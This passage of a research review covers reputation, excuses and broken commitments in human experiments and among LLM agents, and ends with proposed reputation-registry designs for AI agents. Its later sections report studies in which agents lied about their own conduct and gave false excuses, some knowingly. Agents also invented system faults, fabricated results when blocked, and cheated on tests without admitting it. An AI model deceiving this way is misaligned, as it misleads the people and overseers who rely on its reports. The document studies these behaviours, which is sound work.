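People did not give a good rating to a bad donor who refused to help another bad player, whereas simple standing and stern judging do. This reluctance closes the loophole that defeated those two norms in Schmid and colleagues' simulations. But a neutral donor gains a level by helping a cheat and gains nothing by refusing, so people's ratings still give newcomers a reason to help cheats.

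Yamamoto and colleagues also simulated a population that uses the three-level norm, with b = 3, c = 1 and a 2% or 5% chance that intended help fails. Defectors dominated at first, but the population eventually reached almost full cooperation. Most players then helped good and neutral recipients and refused bad ones, so cooperation can survive even when sanctions earn no reward. The third level protects players from accidents, because a good player whose help fails drops only to neutral, still receives help, and becomes good again after the next successful act.

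An opportunist can use the same protection. A player who alternately refuses and helps good recipients moves between good and neutral reputations and always receives help. Without errors, this player earns an average of 2.5 for one turn in each role, compared with 2 for someone who always helps. The simulation left out such players because its strategies depended only on the recipient's reputation. But Swakman and colleagues found a few of them, called "cautious defectors", who helped 60% of the time when their own recent record was poor but only 15% of the time after helping twice in a row.

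### Accidents and intentions

Experimenters study accidents by letting chance change the result of a person's choice. In *Intention and Stochastic Outcomes* (2007), Charness and Levine had an employer choose a high or a low wage, which luck then raised or lowered. A high wage after bad luck came to the same amount as a low wage after good luck. Workers knew both the employer's choice and the luck, and could pay to reward or punish the employer. When the final wage was the same, they treated an employer who had chosen the high wage better than one who had chosen the low wage.

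That comparison shows intentions matter, but a bad outcome can still count against someone who meant well. Cushman, Dreber and colleagues (2009), in *Accidental outcomes guide punishment in a "trembling hand" game*, had one player divide $10 by rolling one of three dice. Each die could produce a selfish, fair or generous split, but each made a different split the most likely. The other player saw which die the first had chosen and could then add to or subtract from the first player's earnings. Both the choice of die and the result of the roll affected this response, and a selfish result mattered more than a selfish choice. By analogy, a supplier whose lorry breaks down may lose some goodwill even with buyers who know the supplier did everything right.

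Outcomes seem to matter less in long relationships. In a follow-up to the 2012 experiment with random errors, the same researchers let players in a repeated game see what their partners had intended. Cooperation rose to about the same level as in games without errors. Most players responded only to intentions, and they used simpler strategies than players who had to guess them. But when cooperation was very profitable, some players forgave an attempted defection that the computer had turned into cooperation, and when it was less profitable, some punished accidental defections.

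Players who can see intentions can immediately forgive accidental defections and retaliate against deliberate ones. They don't need to forgive a first or second defection in case it was an accident, so opportunists have much less room to exploit them. Outside the laboratory, though, observers usually have to rely on the defector's account. A related experiment let players announce what they had tried to do, truthfully or not, and most told the truth. The announcements increased cooperation when cooperating was very profitable but reduced it when cooperating was less profitable, so a system that relies on people's word may work best where they already have good reasons to cooperate.

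Hiding intentions also affected behavior in two one-off games. *Intention-based reciprocity and signaling of intentions* (Toussaert, 2017) studied a game in which a computer could replace one player's decision about whether to trust the other with a random one. This noise made players more pessimistic about each other and discouraged them from starting to trust. Individuals differed widely in how they reacted, which may limit what transparency can achieve. *Reciprocity with stochastic loss* (Chan and Wolk, 2023) studied gifts that could shrink on the way, and only some recipients learned whether there had been a loss. Whether recipients could observe the sender's intention affected how they reciprocated.

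Chan and Wolk also cite an experiment in which people punished unkind intentions even when the outcome was not bad. People may therefore think worse of the supplier who diverted the crates before hearing of the court order, as they should under Gardner's dual view of justification.

In most of these games, the person judging an accident is the one it affected. The results therefore show how victims reciprocate and are only indirect evidence of how an accident changes a reputation among strangers. People who lost nothing might find it easier to overlook the outcome, or they might not bother to ask about the intention.

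### Excuses that serve the defector

In the experiments described so far, defectors either have a real reason to defect or have none. Other experiments examine what people do when they can arrange an excuse for themselves.

Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, asked people to choose either $6 for themselves and $1 for someone else, or $5 each. About three quarters chose the equal split. In a second version, their own payoffs were the same, but they didn't know which option was better for the other person. They could find out for free by clicking a button, and 44% didn't click. When the hidden payoffs were the same as in the first version, fewer than half chose the equal split. Many people were apparently willing to be fair when they knew the consequences, but preferred not to know.

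In a third version, people had a different excuse. A computer could cut in at an unpredictable moment and choose for them at random, and the other person couldn't tell who had made the choice. Again, more people chose the selfish option than when they were clearly responsible.

Andreoni and Bernheim (2009) studied this kind of cover more closely in *Social Image and the 50–50 Norm*. One player decided how to divide $20, but with a known probability a random outcome replaced that decision and could leave the other player almost nothing. Observers saw the final division but not whether it was the player's choice. As random replacement became more likely, fewer players split the money equally and more chose the low amount that chance might have produced. When that amount was $1 instead of nothing, many gave exactly $1.

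Cheating is harder to detect when accidents are common. Suppose that one supplier in ten would divert a delivery if nothing else went wrong. If accidents stop 10% of deliveries, they account for about 53% of the missed ones. If they stop half of all deliveries, the figure is 91%. A missed delivery is then very weak evidence of cheating, so a buyer who judges only by what arrived has hardly any reason to think worse of a supplier who cheated.

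People may also use excuses to convince themselves. Exley (2016), in *Excusing Selfishness in Charitable Giving*, studied risk as a reason not to give. She first found how much money for themselves participants valued as much as a fixed donation to charity. She then offered them lotteries, some paying the participant and others the charity. When participants weren't choosing between themselves and the charity, they treated both kinds of risk much the same. When they had to choose, they became more averse to the risk that a donation would come to nothing and less averse to risk in their own payments, and both changes favored keeping the money.

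Someone who believes such an excuse can offer it sincerely, so being able to spot liars may not help observers. Exley's method suggests that a better test is how the same person behaves when the excuse would not benefit them. If a supplier blames icy roads for missing a low-priced delivery but makes high-priced deliveries on the same roads, ice is probably not the real reason. To notice this, observers need records of completed deliveries as well as missed ones.

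Observers seem to see through some convenient excuses, but not completely. In *Does willful ignorance deflect punishment?* (2014), Bartling, Engl and Weber used a game like Dana and colleagues' and let a third party punish the person who chose. Third parties still punished people who avoided finding out the consequences and then caused an unfair result, but less than people who caused the same result knowingly. This leniency gives opportunists a reason to avoid information even when observers can see that they chose not to know.

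This also matters for excuses based on inability and accident. A supplier who never checks the weather forecast can truthfully say that the frost surprised them. A foreseeable frost would not be an excuse under the sales convention, but the punishment results suggest that people using their own judgment may be more forgiving.

### Inability and override

Of the four grounds for legitimate defection, only sanctions have a substantial experimental literature on reputation. Tateishi and Imada tabulate seven earlier studies of how people use second-order information, and none examines a donor who defected by accident, was unable to help or was ordered to refuse. Accidents are the next best studied, though the research mainly covers how the people affected react.

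Inability to help has received less attention, partly because donors in laboratory games almost always have the money. Favour-trading games like Degan and colleagues' come closer to testing it, but the partner never learns whether the cost of helping was really high. To find out how inability affects reputation, an experimenter would have to tell observers that a donor had nothing to give and vary whether the donor was to blame.

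The largest gap in the evidence concerns overrides, and the nearest evidence is about delegation. In *Shifting the Blame* (2012), Bartling and Fischbacher let one player choose between a fair and an unfair division or pass the decision to a second player. When the second player chose the unfair division, the people who lost out directed most of their punishment at that player and little at the one who had delegated. This suggests that people blame whoever makes the final decision. But the second player was free to be fair, and a person under a stop order is not, so the result doesn't show whether an order would protect the person who obeys it from blame.

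Yamamoto and colleagues' restaurant scenario could provide a direct test if one sentence were added, saying that Bob refuses Alice's shift because the manager has forbidden him to work any more nights that week. Participants would rate him alongside a Bob who refuses without giving a reason and a Bob who agrees to help. The experimenter could then vary whether colleagues had seen the manager's instruction, whether Bob had asked for it, and whether he had decided to refuse before he heard of it. Separate scores for liking and reliability would be more useful than a combined one, because people might like Bob as much as before but stop counting on him for night shifts. The experimenter could also ask what participants think of the manager, since those who excuse Bob may blame the manager instead.

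## How language models judge and excuse defection

Researchers have begun to ask *large language models*, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, the same questions about refusals that they ask people. People ask these models about others' behaviour, so a model's judgement can become part of someone's reputation. Companies also use the models as *agents*, which act for a person or organisation and can break commitments.

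### How models rate a refusal

In *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025) asked 21 models to act as observers. Each of 43,200 prompts described a donor who helped or refused to help someone, gave the model a prior opinion of the recipient, and asked whether the donor was "good" or "bad". The researchers varied the wording, the names and what the recipient needed, such as money or food.

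All the models except Llama 2 7B, a small early model, generally approved of helping a good recipient and disapproved of refusing one. Most also approved of helping a bad recipient, but they disagreed about refusing one. Some condemned the refusal, as in image scoring, and others approved of it, as in simple standing, but most approved in some prompts and not in others. Newer and larger models in most families leaned more towards simple standing, and only Llama 3.3 70B came close to stern judging.

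Nearly all the models rated donors differently depending on the gender and cultural background that the names suggested, but the situation affected the ratings more. Ratings varied most when the prompt was vague, for instance when its only detail was that Liam needed help. Two people who refuse to help the same cheat could get different reputations because of their names.

Pires and colleagues then simulated what would happen if 100 players adopted a model's ratings as their own. Players could help everyone, nobody or only the good, and they tended to copy those who earned more. With b at five times c, error rates of 1% and one shared opinion of each player, cooperation depended heavily on the norm:

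| Norm closest to the model's ratings | Share of encounters in which the donor helped |
|---|---|
| Stern judging | 96% |
| Simple standing | 75% |
| Image scoring | 51% |
| Shunning | 24% |

Most of the models fell between image scoring and simple standing, which would put cooperation between about 50% and 75%. GPT-4o did worse than expected for a model near simple standing, because it sometimes approved of refusing good recipients.

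The ranking reversed when each player kept private opinions. Llama 3.3 70B's ratings had sustained the most cooperation but now sustained almost none, because under stern judging one disagreement keeps producing others. Claude 3.5 Haiku's ratings were close to image scoring and still supported a moderate level of cooperation, since disagreements about a recipient don't affect observers who ignore that person's record. So a model that works well in one central reputation system could do badly if people ran separate copies with separate memories.

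The researchers also tried to steer the ratings. In one prompt, they told models that a rating could affect other people's choices and that the goal was to maximise cooperation. Every model they tried this on moved towards image scoring, although that norm had sustained less cooperation than simple standing when opinions were shared. Asking models to imagine themselves in the donor's place had no consistent effect. Phi-4 became more lenient and Gemini 1.5 Pro harsher.

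The newest of the 21 models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, date from early 2025, and their makers have since replaced them several times. The results show how far ratings can differ between models, but not how a current model would rate a refusal.

Wei and colleagues tested two newer models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on their three-player public goods game. They asked the models to rate each action in each combination of reputations 50 times, and called the actions X and Y so that the word "defect" would not influence the ratings. Both models mostly approved of contributing and disapproved of withholding regardless of the partners' reputations, which is close to image scoring.

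The researchers then added background knowledge to the prompt. One version described what the leading eight norms have in common, and another explained that the norm should sustain cooperation while resisting free riders, and that defection can be acceptable. With either addition, both models approved more often of withholding from bad partners, mainly when both partners were bad. When exactly one was bad, they approved only in a minority of runs, although stable cooperation in this game depends on good players withholding in that case. Defectors could therefore spread if everyone adopted these ratings.

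Part of the disagreement between models may come from the answer format. People tend to rate refusing to help a cheat as neutral, but both studies offered the models only two ratings. Pires and colleagues had to allow for answers such as "neutral" from models that did not follow the instructions. A model that followed them but leaned neither way would have to pick one of the two ratings, and small changes in wording could then change which one it picked.

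### Hearing an unverified reason

Both studies cover only sanctions. For accidents, inability and overrides, an observer often has to decide whether to believe the defector.

*The Follow-Up Effect* (2026) tests models that approve or deny requests, such as insurance claims, under written rules. The model receives a sheet of verified facts and a note from the customer, with a warning that the note is unverified. In 130 of the cases, the sheet shows that one required item is missing, such as a receipt or the date of a hardship, so the model should refuse. The customer can try to make up for the missing item, for example by claiming that a supervisor has already approved the request. The paper reports that models can favour unverified claims that customers send separately, so an invented excuse may succeed partly because it was sent separately.

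A model can also recognise what someone did without holding them responsible for the consequences. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026), a paper on healthcare decisions, models and people largely agreed about whether patients were responsible for harmful behaviour. But models that answered without first reasoning step by step held patients less responsible than people did for the resulting disease. Models that reasoned first stayed close to the human answers. If the same pattern holds for broken commitments, a model could agree that a supplier skipped the servicing and still treat the breakdown as bad luck.

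### Gossip between agents

In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied agents that both act and report on others. The agents played a repeated donation game with b = 5 and c = 1, and were told to maximise their own long-run payoffs. No two agents met twice, and only the recipient saw what the donor did. The recipient then posted a public message about the donor in one of five tones, from praise to harsh criticism. Later donors could read all earlier messages before deciding whether to help.

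The researchers also replaced the messages with labels of 0 or 1, with or without telling the agents that 1 meant approval. In a further test, they kept the messages but let donors report on themselves as well. The table shows how often donors helped:

| Model | No gossip | Worded gossip | Labels, meaning agreed | Labels, no agreed meaning | Worded gossip and self-reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
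| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | 0% | 100% | 100% | 82% | 100% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 36% | 99% | 100% | 99% | 92% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% | 99% | 20% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | 0% | 94% | 100% | 87% | 73% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% | 81% | 10% | 15% |
| Kimi K2 | 0% | 73% | 56% | 3% | 22% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% | 36% | 19% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% | 47% | 26% | 71% |

Without gossip, six of the eight models never helped, which is the best policy for a self-interested agent if nobody else learns what it did. With gossip in words, every model helped in at least 60% of encounters. DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner and o4-mini also responded to incentives. When each round counted for only a tenth as much as the one before, helping others to earn a good reputation was no longer worthwhile, and both models almost entirely stopped helping, while GPT-4o Mini still helped every time.

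Zhu and colleagues conclude that labels cannot fully replace worded gossip. The table suggests that knowing what the labels mean matters more than whether gossip comes as labels or words. Once agents knew the meanings, four of the eight models helped at least as often with labels as with worded gossip. The other four helped less, but each figure averages only five runs, so chance could explain any one of those gaps.

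Written messages should help most when a donor has a reason that a label cannot convey, such as a breakdown or a stop order. Donors in this game had no such reasons, so the comparison does not test that advantage. The protocol also handles sanctions poorly because only recipients post messages, so a donor who refuses to help a cheat has to rely on the cheat to describe the refusal.

Some agents posted false gossip without being told to. A Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite agent praised a defector for cooperating, and a Qwen3 agent accused a donor who had just helped it of defecting. To test resistance to deliberate lies, Zhu and colleagues added two attackers who always defected, praised each other and falsely criticised the ordinary agents. With most models, the ordinary agents still earned more than the attackers. The more capable agents checked the messages against their own experience and helped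 the attackers less.

Self-reports did more damage to cooperation. Llama 4 Maverick, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 often defected and claimed to have cooperated, and all three cooperated far less than when only recipients gossiped. DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner and o4-mini almost always cooperated and told the truth. One Qwen3 agent wrote in its reasoning that the recipient would contradict it, but that later agents would not know whom to believe because neither side had a record yet.

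### Apologies and what followed

In *From Apology to Action*, Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents that apologise go on to cooperate, using four commercial models (GPT-5.5, Mistral Large 3, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro). In each game, they told two copies of the same model how a round of the prisoner's dilemma had ended. Each copy decided whether to apologise and chose a reason from a list. After seeing what the other had decided, each chose whether to cooperate in the next round. The experiments produced 8,640 game records, and in most of them the agents also learned how an earlier round had ended and who had apologised.

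GPT-5.5 and Gemini apologised almost every time they had defected, and rarely when they had cooperated. Mistral apologised almost every time it had cooperated and its partner had defected. After defecting against a cooperative partner, Claude apologised about 70% of the time if both agents had apologised in the earlier round, but only 23% of the time if Claude alone had apologised.

The table shows what happened after an agent had defected against a cooperative partner and apologised:

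| Model | Apologiser cooperated next | Partner cooperated next |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 96% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73% | 76% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 48% | 21% |

When Claude had defected in this way and not apologised, it cooperated only 41% of the time, so its apologies were some guide to whether it would cooperate. Mistral's apologies could be misleading, since after mutual defection it cooperated 49% of the time if it had apologised and 94% if it had not. The reasons agents gave were no more reliable. When they had exploited a partner and said they wanted to repair trust, both agents cooperated next in about 74% of Claude's games but only 23% of Mistral's.

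These mismatches need not be attempts to deceive. In some games, Claude proposed that both agents "cooperate" by choosing the option the rules defined as defection, and then chose it.

In 480 of the games, agents that apologised could also take over some of their partner's penalty points. They did so only after defecting. The next table again covers agents that had defected against a cooperative partner, with 30 games for each model:

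| Model | Paid apologies | Both cooperated after a paid apology | Both cooperated after an unpaid apology |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 29 | 29 of 29 | Only one such game |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8 | 8 of 8 | 4 of 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14 | 3 of 14 | 9 of 16 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 30 | 1 of 30 | No such games |

The agents chose for themselves whether to apologise and pay, so whatever led an agent to pay may also have affected what both agents did next. Without random assignment, the results don't show that payment had any effect, even though Gemini's look like strong support for paid apologies and Claude's look like evidence against them.

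Mistral's results are hard to reconcile with the idea that a large enough payment proves good faith. Across the three versions of the game, defecting had saved it an average of 3 penalty points, and it paid back an average of 3.5. It then cooperated in only 18 of the next 30 rounds, and its partner cooperated in only one. However, penalty points may mean little to a language model, and the payments had no effect on any later payoff.

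### Excuses that models invent

*Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) gives agents a good reason to refuse a task and a duty not to reveal it. In a simulated company, personal agents divide two tasks among four employees. Two data scientists have messaged friends in confidence that they won't work with a colleague because of his harassment and sexist comments, but one of them has to work with him. Their agents can read those messages and have instructions to keep private matters private. Another agent presses anyone who turns down a task to name the actual obstacle.

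An agent could stay honest by declining to explain or by accepting the task. Of 140 agents running on seven *open-weight* models, which anyone can download, 135 tried to avoid the colleague. Of those, 41 made false claims, for example that their employee was especially well prepared for the other task. Another 66 gave a true consideration as if it were the real reason. Before making their false claims, 20 of the 41 agents had acknowledged in their written reasoning that the claims were false.

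Nobody had told the agents to deceive. But when the researchers varied the instructions, agents that had to protect confidences deceived more often:

| Instruction about confidentiality | Revealed the real reason | Made a false claim | Gave a true but misleading reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71% | 21% | 38% |
| Medium | 29% | 29% | 47% |
| Strong | 1% | 28% | 41% |

Some agents are counted in more than one column because they both revealed the real reason and deceived. An instruction never to lie did not reduce false claims.

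These agents were trying to protect someone from harassment, so an observer who caught the false claim and concluded that the refusal was opportunistic would be wrong. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), which tests whether agents wrongly deny people what a policy entitles them to, assesses whether a claim is false separately from whether the refusal was justified. Its grading rules count an invented fee, deadline or system limit as a false claim even when the agent was right to refuse.

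An agent may also present an override as a technical fault. *Is Your Agent Playing Dead?* (Rodríguez, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) describes a simulated bank agent that was told to help customers while its access rules blocked what they asked for. When the agent had other options, such as referring the customer elsewhere, it invented no faults in 360 turns of conversation. After the researchers removed more of these options, it invented system faults in six of eight long sessions. The model was GPT-4o, which is now old, and its instructions permitted plausible explanations and hinted at such tactics.

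Taraz and colleagues also gave agents a ready-made excuse. Someone outside the team asks the employee for a meeting at 4pm, and shortly afterwards a colleague the employee wants to avoid proposes the same time. GPT-5.6 Sol cited the 4pm commitment as if it could not be moved in eight of ten runs, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so in two at most. When the employee had no wish to avoid the colleague, agents usually asked to reschedule. The researchers exposed the excuse by checking how agents behaved when they did not need one, a method also used in Exley's experiments on charitable giving. Checking the calendar would not have exposed it, because the appointment was real.

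GPT-5.6 Sol had done better in the main test, where 11 of its 20 agents made no deceptive statements. Stricter confidentiality instructions may explain part of the difference, but evidently an agent that behaves well when it has to construct a reason can still behave badly when a convenient one is available.

Agents that cannot do a task sometimes hide this instead of using it as an excuse. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 11 models 200 tasks with obstacles such as broken tools. The agents typically guessed results, substituted other sources or fabricated files. *Empty Commitments* (2026) locates the fault in the original promise, because agents agree to things they have no means of doing. In a basic set-up, close to half of the responses from open-weight models failed this way. Such an agent gains nothing by breaking its promise, but its inability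 is a weak excuse because the obstacle already existed when it made the promise.

Agents can make false excuses without any apparent plan to deceive. In one condition of *Social Priors* (2026), where agents share a limited resource, they made excuses in 12 of 15 runs and false claims about their own conduct in 9. Yet the private decisions the researchers examined contained no plans to mislead.

Catching a false claim depends on what the system records. In the simulated trading of *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026), agents made 137 false claims about past payments and 70 about past deliveries. The ledger could have disproved every false payment claim, and in 73% of those cases the agent had consulted it within the previous simulated day. To check deliveries, agents could look up only current stock, which was enough to disprove just four of the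 70 claims.

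## What reputation mechanisms for AI agents need

A reputation system can expose a false excuse only if it has a record to check the excuse against. Developers have begun building public registries where agents can look up partners they have never dealt with, but these registries contain mostly scores and little information about why deals failed.

### What agent registries record

*ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) is a proposed standard for recording agents' identities and ratings on blockchains, which are public ledgers that many computers maintain together. The first draft was published in August 2025, and the registries went live on Ethereum in January 2026. The identity registry gives each agent a number and a link to a file about its services, the reputation registry stores ratings, and the validation registry is for independent checks of an agent's work. In *Can Trustless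 Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) counted more than 170,000 registered agents on three blockchains by mid-May 2026, but found no working validation registry on any of the three.

A rating has a number, two free-form tags that name what it measures, and an optional link to a file with details such as the task or proof of payment. SATI's *Agent Reputation Guide* reproduces the standard's example tags, which include quality, uptime, success rate and response time. None gives a reason for failure. Raters could write "stopped by principal" in a tag or in the file, but without an agreed vocabulary other agents would not know to look for it. Online catalogues can also collect one-to-five-star ratings from users and publish them under the quality tag, which leaves no room for a reason. Summaries then drop any remaining detail. For example, the format in HOL's *HCS-25 (Signal)*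 keeps an agent's average score, the number of ratings, their source and the date.

*ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for paid jobs, has the nearest thing to a field for why a task ended. The client puts the payment into *escrow*, where neither side can touch it, the provider submits the work, and an evaluator decides whether to release the money. Whoever completes or rejects the job may attach a reason, but a job that expires ends without one. The reason comes from the client or the evaluator, and a provider that abandons the job has no field for explaining why. One contributor to the *ERC-8183* discussion has proposed strongly recommending the reason field and giving it a standard format that feeds directly into ERC-8004 ratings.

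### A purchasing agent withdraws

Suppose a juice company's purchasing agent agrees on Monday to buy a hundred crates of fruit from a grower for $2,000, and the grower turns other buyers away. On Wednesday the agent withdraws, and the grower can get only $1,700 for the crates elsewhere. The agent may have withdrawn because a manager stopped the purchase, because a safety rule forbade it after new tests found too much pesticide on the fruit, because the payment service failed, or because the agent found the same fruit for $1,800.

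| Why the agent withdrew | Who knows the truth | Who could fake it | Whose reputation should suffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A manager stopped it | The manager and the agent | The agent, by inventing an order, or the company, by ordering a stop to get a lower price | The company's |
| A safety rule forbade it | Whoever can see both the rule and the test results | The company, with a rule that could forbid anything, or the agent, by misreporting the tests | Nobody's, if the rule fits the facts |
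| The payment service failed | The payment service | The agent, by never trying to pay | The payment service's, or the company's if it should have had a backup |
| It found a better price | The agent, and usually the company | Either, by giving one of the other three reasons | That of whoever decided to switch |

ERC-8004 is designed mainly for clients to rate providers, but it allows anyone to rate an agent except that agent's owner or operator. The grower could therefore give the purchasing agent a zero in all four cases.

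The table assumes that the agent and the company have separate records. If a manager orders the agent to stop, the agent is right to obey, even if the manager only wanted a lower price, and the company's record should show the manager's decision. If the agent drops the deal for a better price without asking, the fault starts with the agent, but the company keeps the $200 saving. A company that could blame its software and keep the money would have little reason to fix the software, so it should answer for the grower's loss in either case.

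An agent's record can also go out of date when the company replaces the model behind the agent. The agent keeps its ID and its ratings, although it may now behave quite differently. The record should therefore show which version each rating applies to.

### Exceptions agreed before the deal

The lenders in Grossman and Van Huyck's model did not mind defaults they had expected and priced in. Growers can likewise price in the risk of a stopped purchase if the company tells them on Monday what could stop it. If managers stop 5% of purchases and each stop costs the grower $300, adding about $16 to the price of each completed deal covers the loss.

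A company could abuse declared exceptions by including one for "any safety concern", which would excuse almost anything. Growers can charge more for such a broad clause, but only if they can see how often the company has used it. No list of exceptions will be complete. If a regulator bans a pesticide after the deal is made, the company should be able to cite the ban even though the deal didn't mention it. An exception raised after the deal needs stronger evidence from outside the company than one declared beforehand.

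Some rules also stop working once everyone can read them. A seller who knows exactly what triggers a fraud check can stay just below the trigger. The company can instead publish a *hash* of its rules, a short code computed from a document that changes if anyone alters the document. The hash doesn't reveal the rules, but an auditor can use it later to confirm that they existed on Monday. A participant in the *ERC-8183* (2026) discussion describes the same technique for evaluators, who can commit to their reasoning without the blockchain having to interpret it. The company must attach one hash to each deal. Otherwise it could publish hashes of several contradictory rules and later reveal whichever one suited it.

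### A signed record of the stop

An agent could easily invent a stop order, so the record should come from the person who gave it. The manager writes a short message containing the deal's number and the time, and signs it with a digital key that the agent cannot use. An independent service adds its own timestamp so nobody can backdate the order. The grower can then verify that somebody with authority at the company stopped the purchase on Wednesday morning.

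An agent should halt as soon as it receives an order that it has good reason to think is genuine, and the manager can sign the paperwork afterwards. If a rival forged the order, the agent still acted in good faith, like a seller who obeys an invalid government order under the Iowa Code.

A signature puts the stop on the company's record, where a pattern can emerge, but it doesn't prove why the manager stopped the purchase. A manager who hears of the $1,800 offer can still sign a genuine order. Suppose the company stops 2% of its purchases when prices are steady or rising and 12% when they have fallen. If its other reasons for stopping are equally common in both periods, about five in six of the stops after a price fall were because of the price. An auditor would still have to rule out a common cause, since news of contaminated fruit could lower prices and trigger safety rules at the same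 time.

### If being stopped costs reputation

Suppose the manager learns on Wednesday that the purchase would cause $800 of harm on average, and that cancelling would cost the company $700, including $300 in compensation to the grower. The manager cancels. If cancelling also cost the company $200 of future business by hurting its reputation, the total would be $900 and the manager would let the purchase go ahead. The extra penalty wouldn't help the grower, because the $300 already covers the loss.

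The agent's own score creates a similar problem. An agent that tries to protect its score has an incentive to pay before a stop order can arrive, or to describe the deal to the manager as safer than it is. Even if agents don't try to protect their scores, companies that choose purchasing software by its completion rate will favour software that people rarely manage to interrupt.

The simplest remedy is to leave properly stopped deals out of the agent's score. An agent that completed 90 deals and obeyed ten stop orders would then have completed 90 out of 90. Stops should not earn extra credit, because an agent could then raise its score by proposing deals that somebody has to stop. The record could note separately whether the agent ever continued a deal after a stop order.

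Growers still need to know that one deal in ten with this company falls through. The company should therefore have two scores, one for *reliability*, the share of agreed deals it completes for whatever reason, and one for *good faith*, which falls only after an opportunistic defection. Compare two companies with 100 deals each:

| | Completed | Stopped for verified reasons | Dropped for a better price |
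|---|---|---|---|
| First company | 90 | 10 | 0 |
| Second company | 97 | 0 | 3 |

The second company looks better if we count only completed deals, and a grower whose fruit will spoil by Friday may reasonably prefer it. But a grower who wants a fixed price for the whole season should prefer the first, because the second is likely to leave when prices fall.

People might look only at the first score, since most participants in Swakman and colleagues' experiment ignored the circumstances of a refusal even when the information was free. Software can easily read both scores, but its programmer has to decide to use them.

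Separate scores still leave some pressure on the company, because a lower reliability score loses it some business. The company can reduce that pressure without hiding anything from growers by having a manager approve large purchases before the agent commits to them. The reliability score should count only deals that both sides had agreed to, so that stopping an agent during negotiations would not lower it.

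### If safety is the cheapest excuse

Suppose instead that an agent could always clear its record by citing safety, without paying compensation or being checked. An agent that finds the $1,800 offer could then save $200 by looking for a safety rule that could apply. Governments made a similar choice when they preferred antidumping rules to the escape clause.

Honest companies would suffer too, because growers who had seen enough convenient safety refusals would stop believing the genuine ones. A company that refused because it had found pesticide would then lose as much reputation as one that refused because it had found a better price.

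A safety claim therefore needs the same kind of evidence as any other. The safety rule should predate the deal, and an independent laboratory can sign the test results. The company's next actions are often stronger evidence. If it cited pesticide when it refused this fruit and then bought fruit with the same residue for $200 less, safety was not the reason. Buying elsewhere proves nothing by itself, since a company that rightly refuses contaminated fruit still needs fruit to make its juice.

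Scrutiny might make companies hesitate to refuse even when they have a genuine reason. To limit this, the agent should be free to refuse first, and any check should come afterwards. A company that refused because of a laboratory's mistake should compensate the grower but keep its good-faith score. That score should fall only if the company knew its claim was false or did not care to check it.

### Compensation without disgrace

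The grower loses $300 whatever the agent's reason for withdrawing. If the company agrees on Monday to pay the grower $300 for any withdrawal, the grower can avoid much of the argument about reasons. Switching to the $1,800 offer would then leave the company $100 worse off, so nobody would need to find out whether it was tempted.

AgentBond, a proposal in the *ERC-8183* discussion, has providers post a bond before they accept work, and the client receives the money if the provider fails. It also calculates reputation partly from how often an agent has forfeited its bond. Counting forfeitures this way would bring back the penalty for a company whose manager stopped a dangerous purchase. Paying the bond should settle the company's debt to the grower without changing its good-faith score, unless there is separate evidence of bad faith.

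A weakness of a fixed payment is that a rich opportunist can buy its way out. If the other fruit costs only $1,500, the company saves $500, pays $300 and keeps $200. The grower has lost nothing, but other growers would still want to know that this company breaks agreements when doing so is profitable. Its good-faith score should therefore fall even though it paid, unless the agreement explicitly allowed it to withdraw for $300, because then it would have broken no promise.

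Bonds also tie up money. A company with a hundred open deals would have to set aside $30,000, which a large firm may hardly notice and a small one may not have. A small firm with a good record could promise to pay later instead.

Two kinds of safety stop need different treatment. If the grower's fruit was contaminated, paying the grower would reward the wrongdoer, so the $300 should stay in escrow until somebody has checked the tests. If the stop mainly protects other people, a company that bears the whole cost may prefer not to look for problems. Buyers could share that cost by paying into a fund. If 1% of deals end in such a stop, a $3 levy on every deal would cover them. Because withdrawing would then cost the company nothing, the fund should pay only for verified stops.

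### Claims nobody can verify

A payment service can sign a record that it was down on Wednesday morning, but that doesn't show that the agent tried to pay. If the service also logs failed attempts, the agent has good evidence that it tried. Often there will be no such log, and others will have to rely on the agent's word.

An agent's own account of why it defected is weak evidence. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five models in a British government test cheated on cyber tasks and that most would not admit it when asked. Agents in the *Trilemma* experiments also sometimes concealed a legitimate reason by giving a false one.

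Rejecting every unverified claim would penalise honest agents for bad luck, so a system can instead accept a limited number of such claims, as Möbius's chips limit favours. Suppose an honest agent has a 1% chance of an unprovable failure in each deal, independent of its other deals. Over 100 deals, 63% of honest agents will have at least one such failure. If the system overlooks one failure per agent, 26% of honest agents will exceed the allowance. If it overlooks three, about 2% will. An opportunist can also use all three, presumably on the deals where defecting gains it the most, so the allowance should depend on the value of the deals as well as their number. When an agent exceeds its allowance, the system can require evidence for its next excuse before lowering its good-faith score.

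### Audits and what they cost

Random audits can deter false claims that compensation fails to deter. In the example where the company keeps $200 after paying the grower, suppose exposure would cost it $2,000 in future business. If audits are accurate and unpredictable, checking slightly more than one claim in ten makes a false claim unprofitable. If each audit costs $50 and a company makes five claims in 100 deals, auditing it would cost about $25, or 25 cents a deal.

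Auditors also make mistakes, so the earlier condition on error rates applies to them too. It matters most for safety rules, where an auditor may have to judge both whether a rule existed and whether it was reasonable. An auditor who depends on the company for work has a reason to be lenient, so the registry or the growers should choose the auditor.

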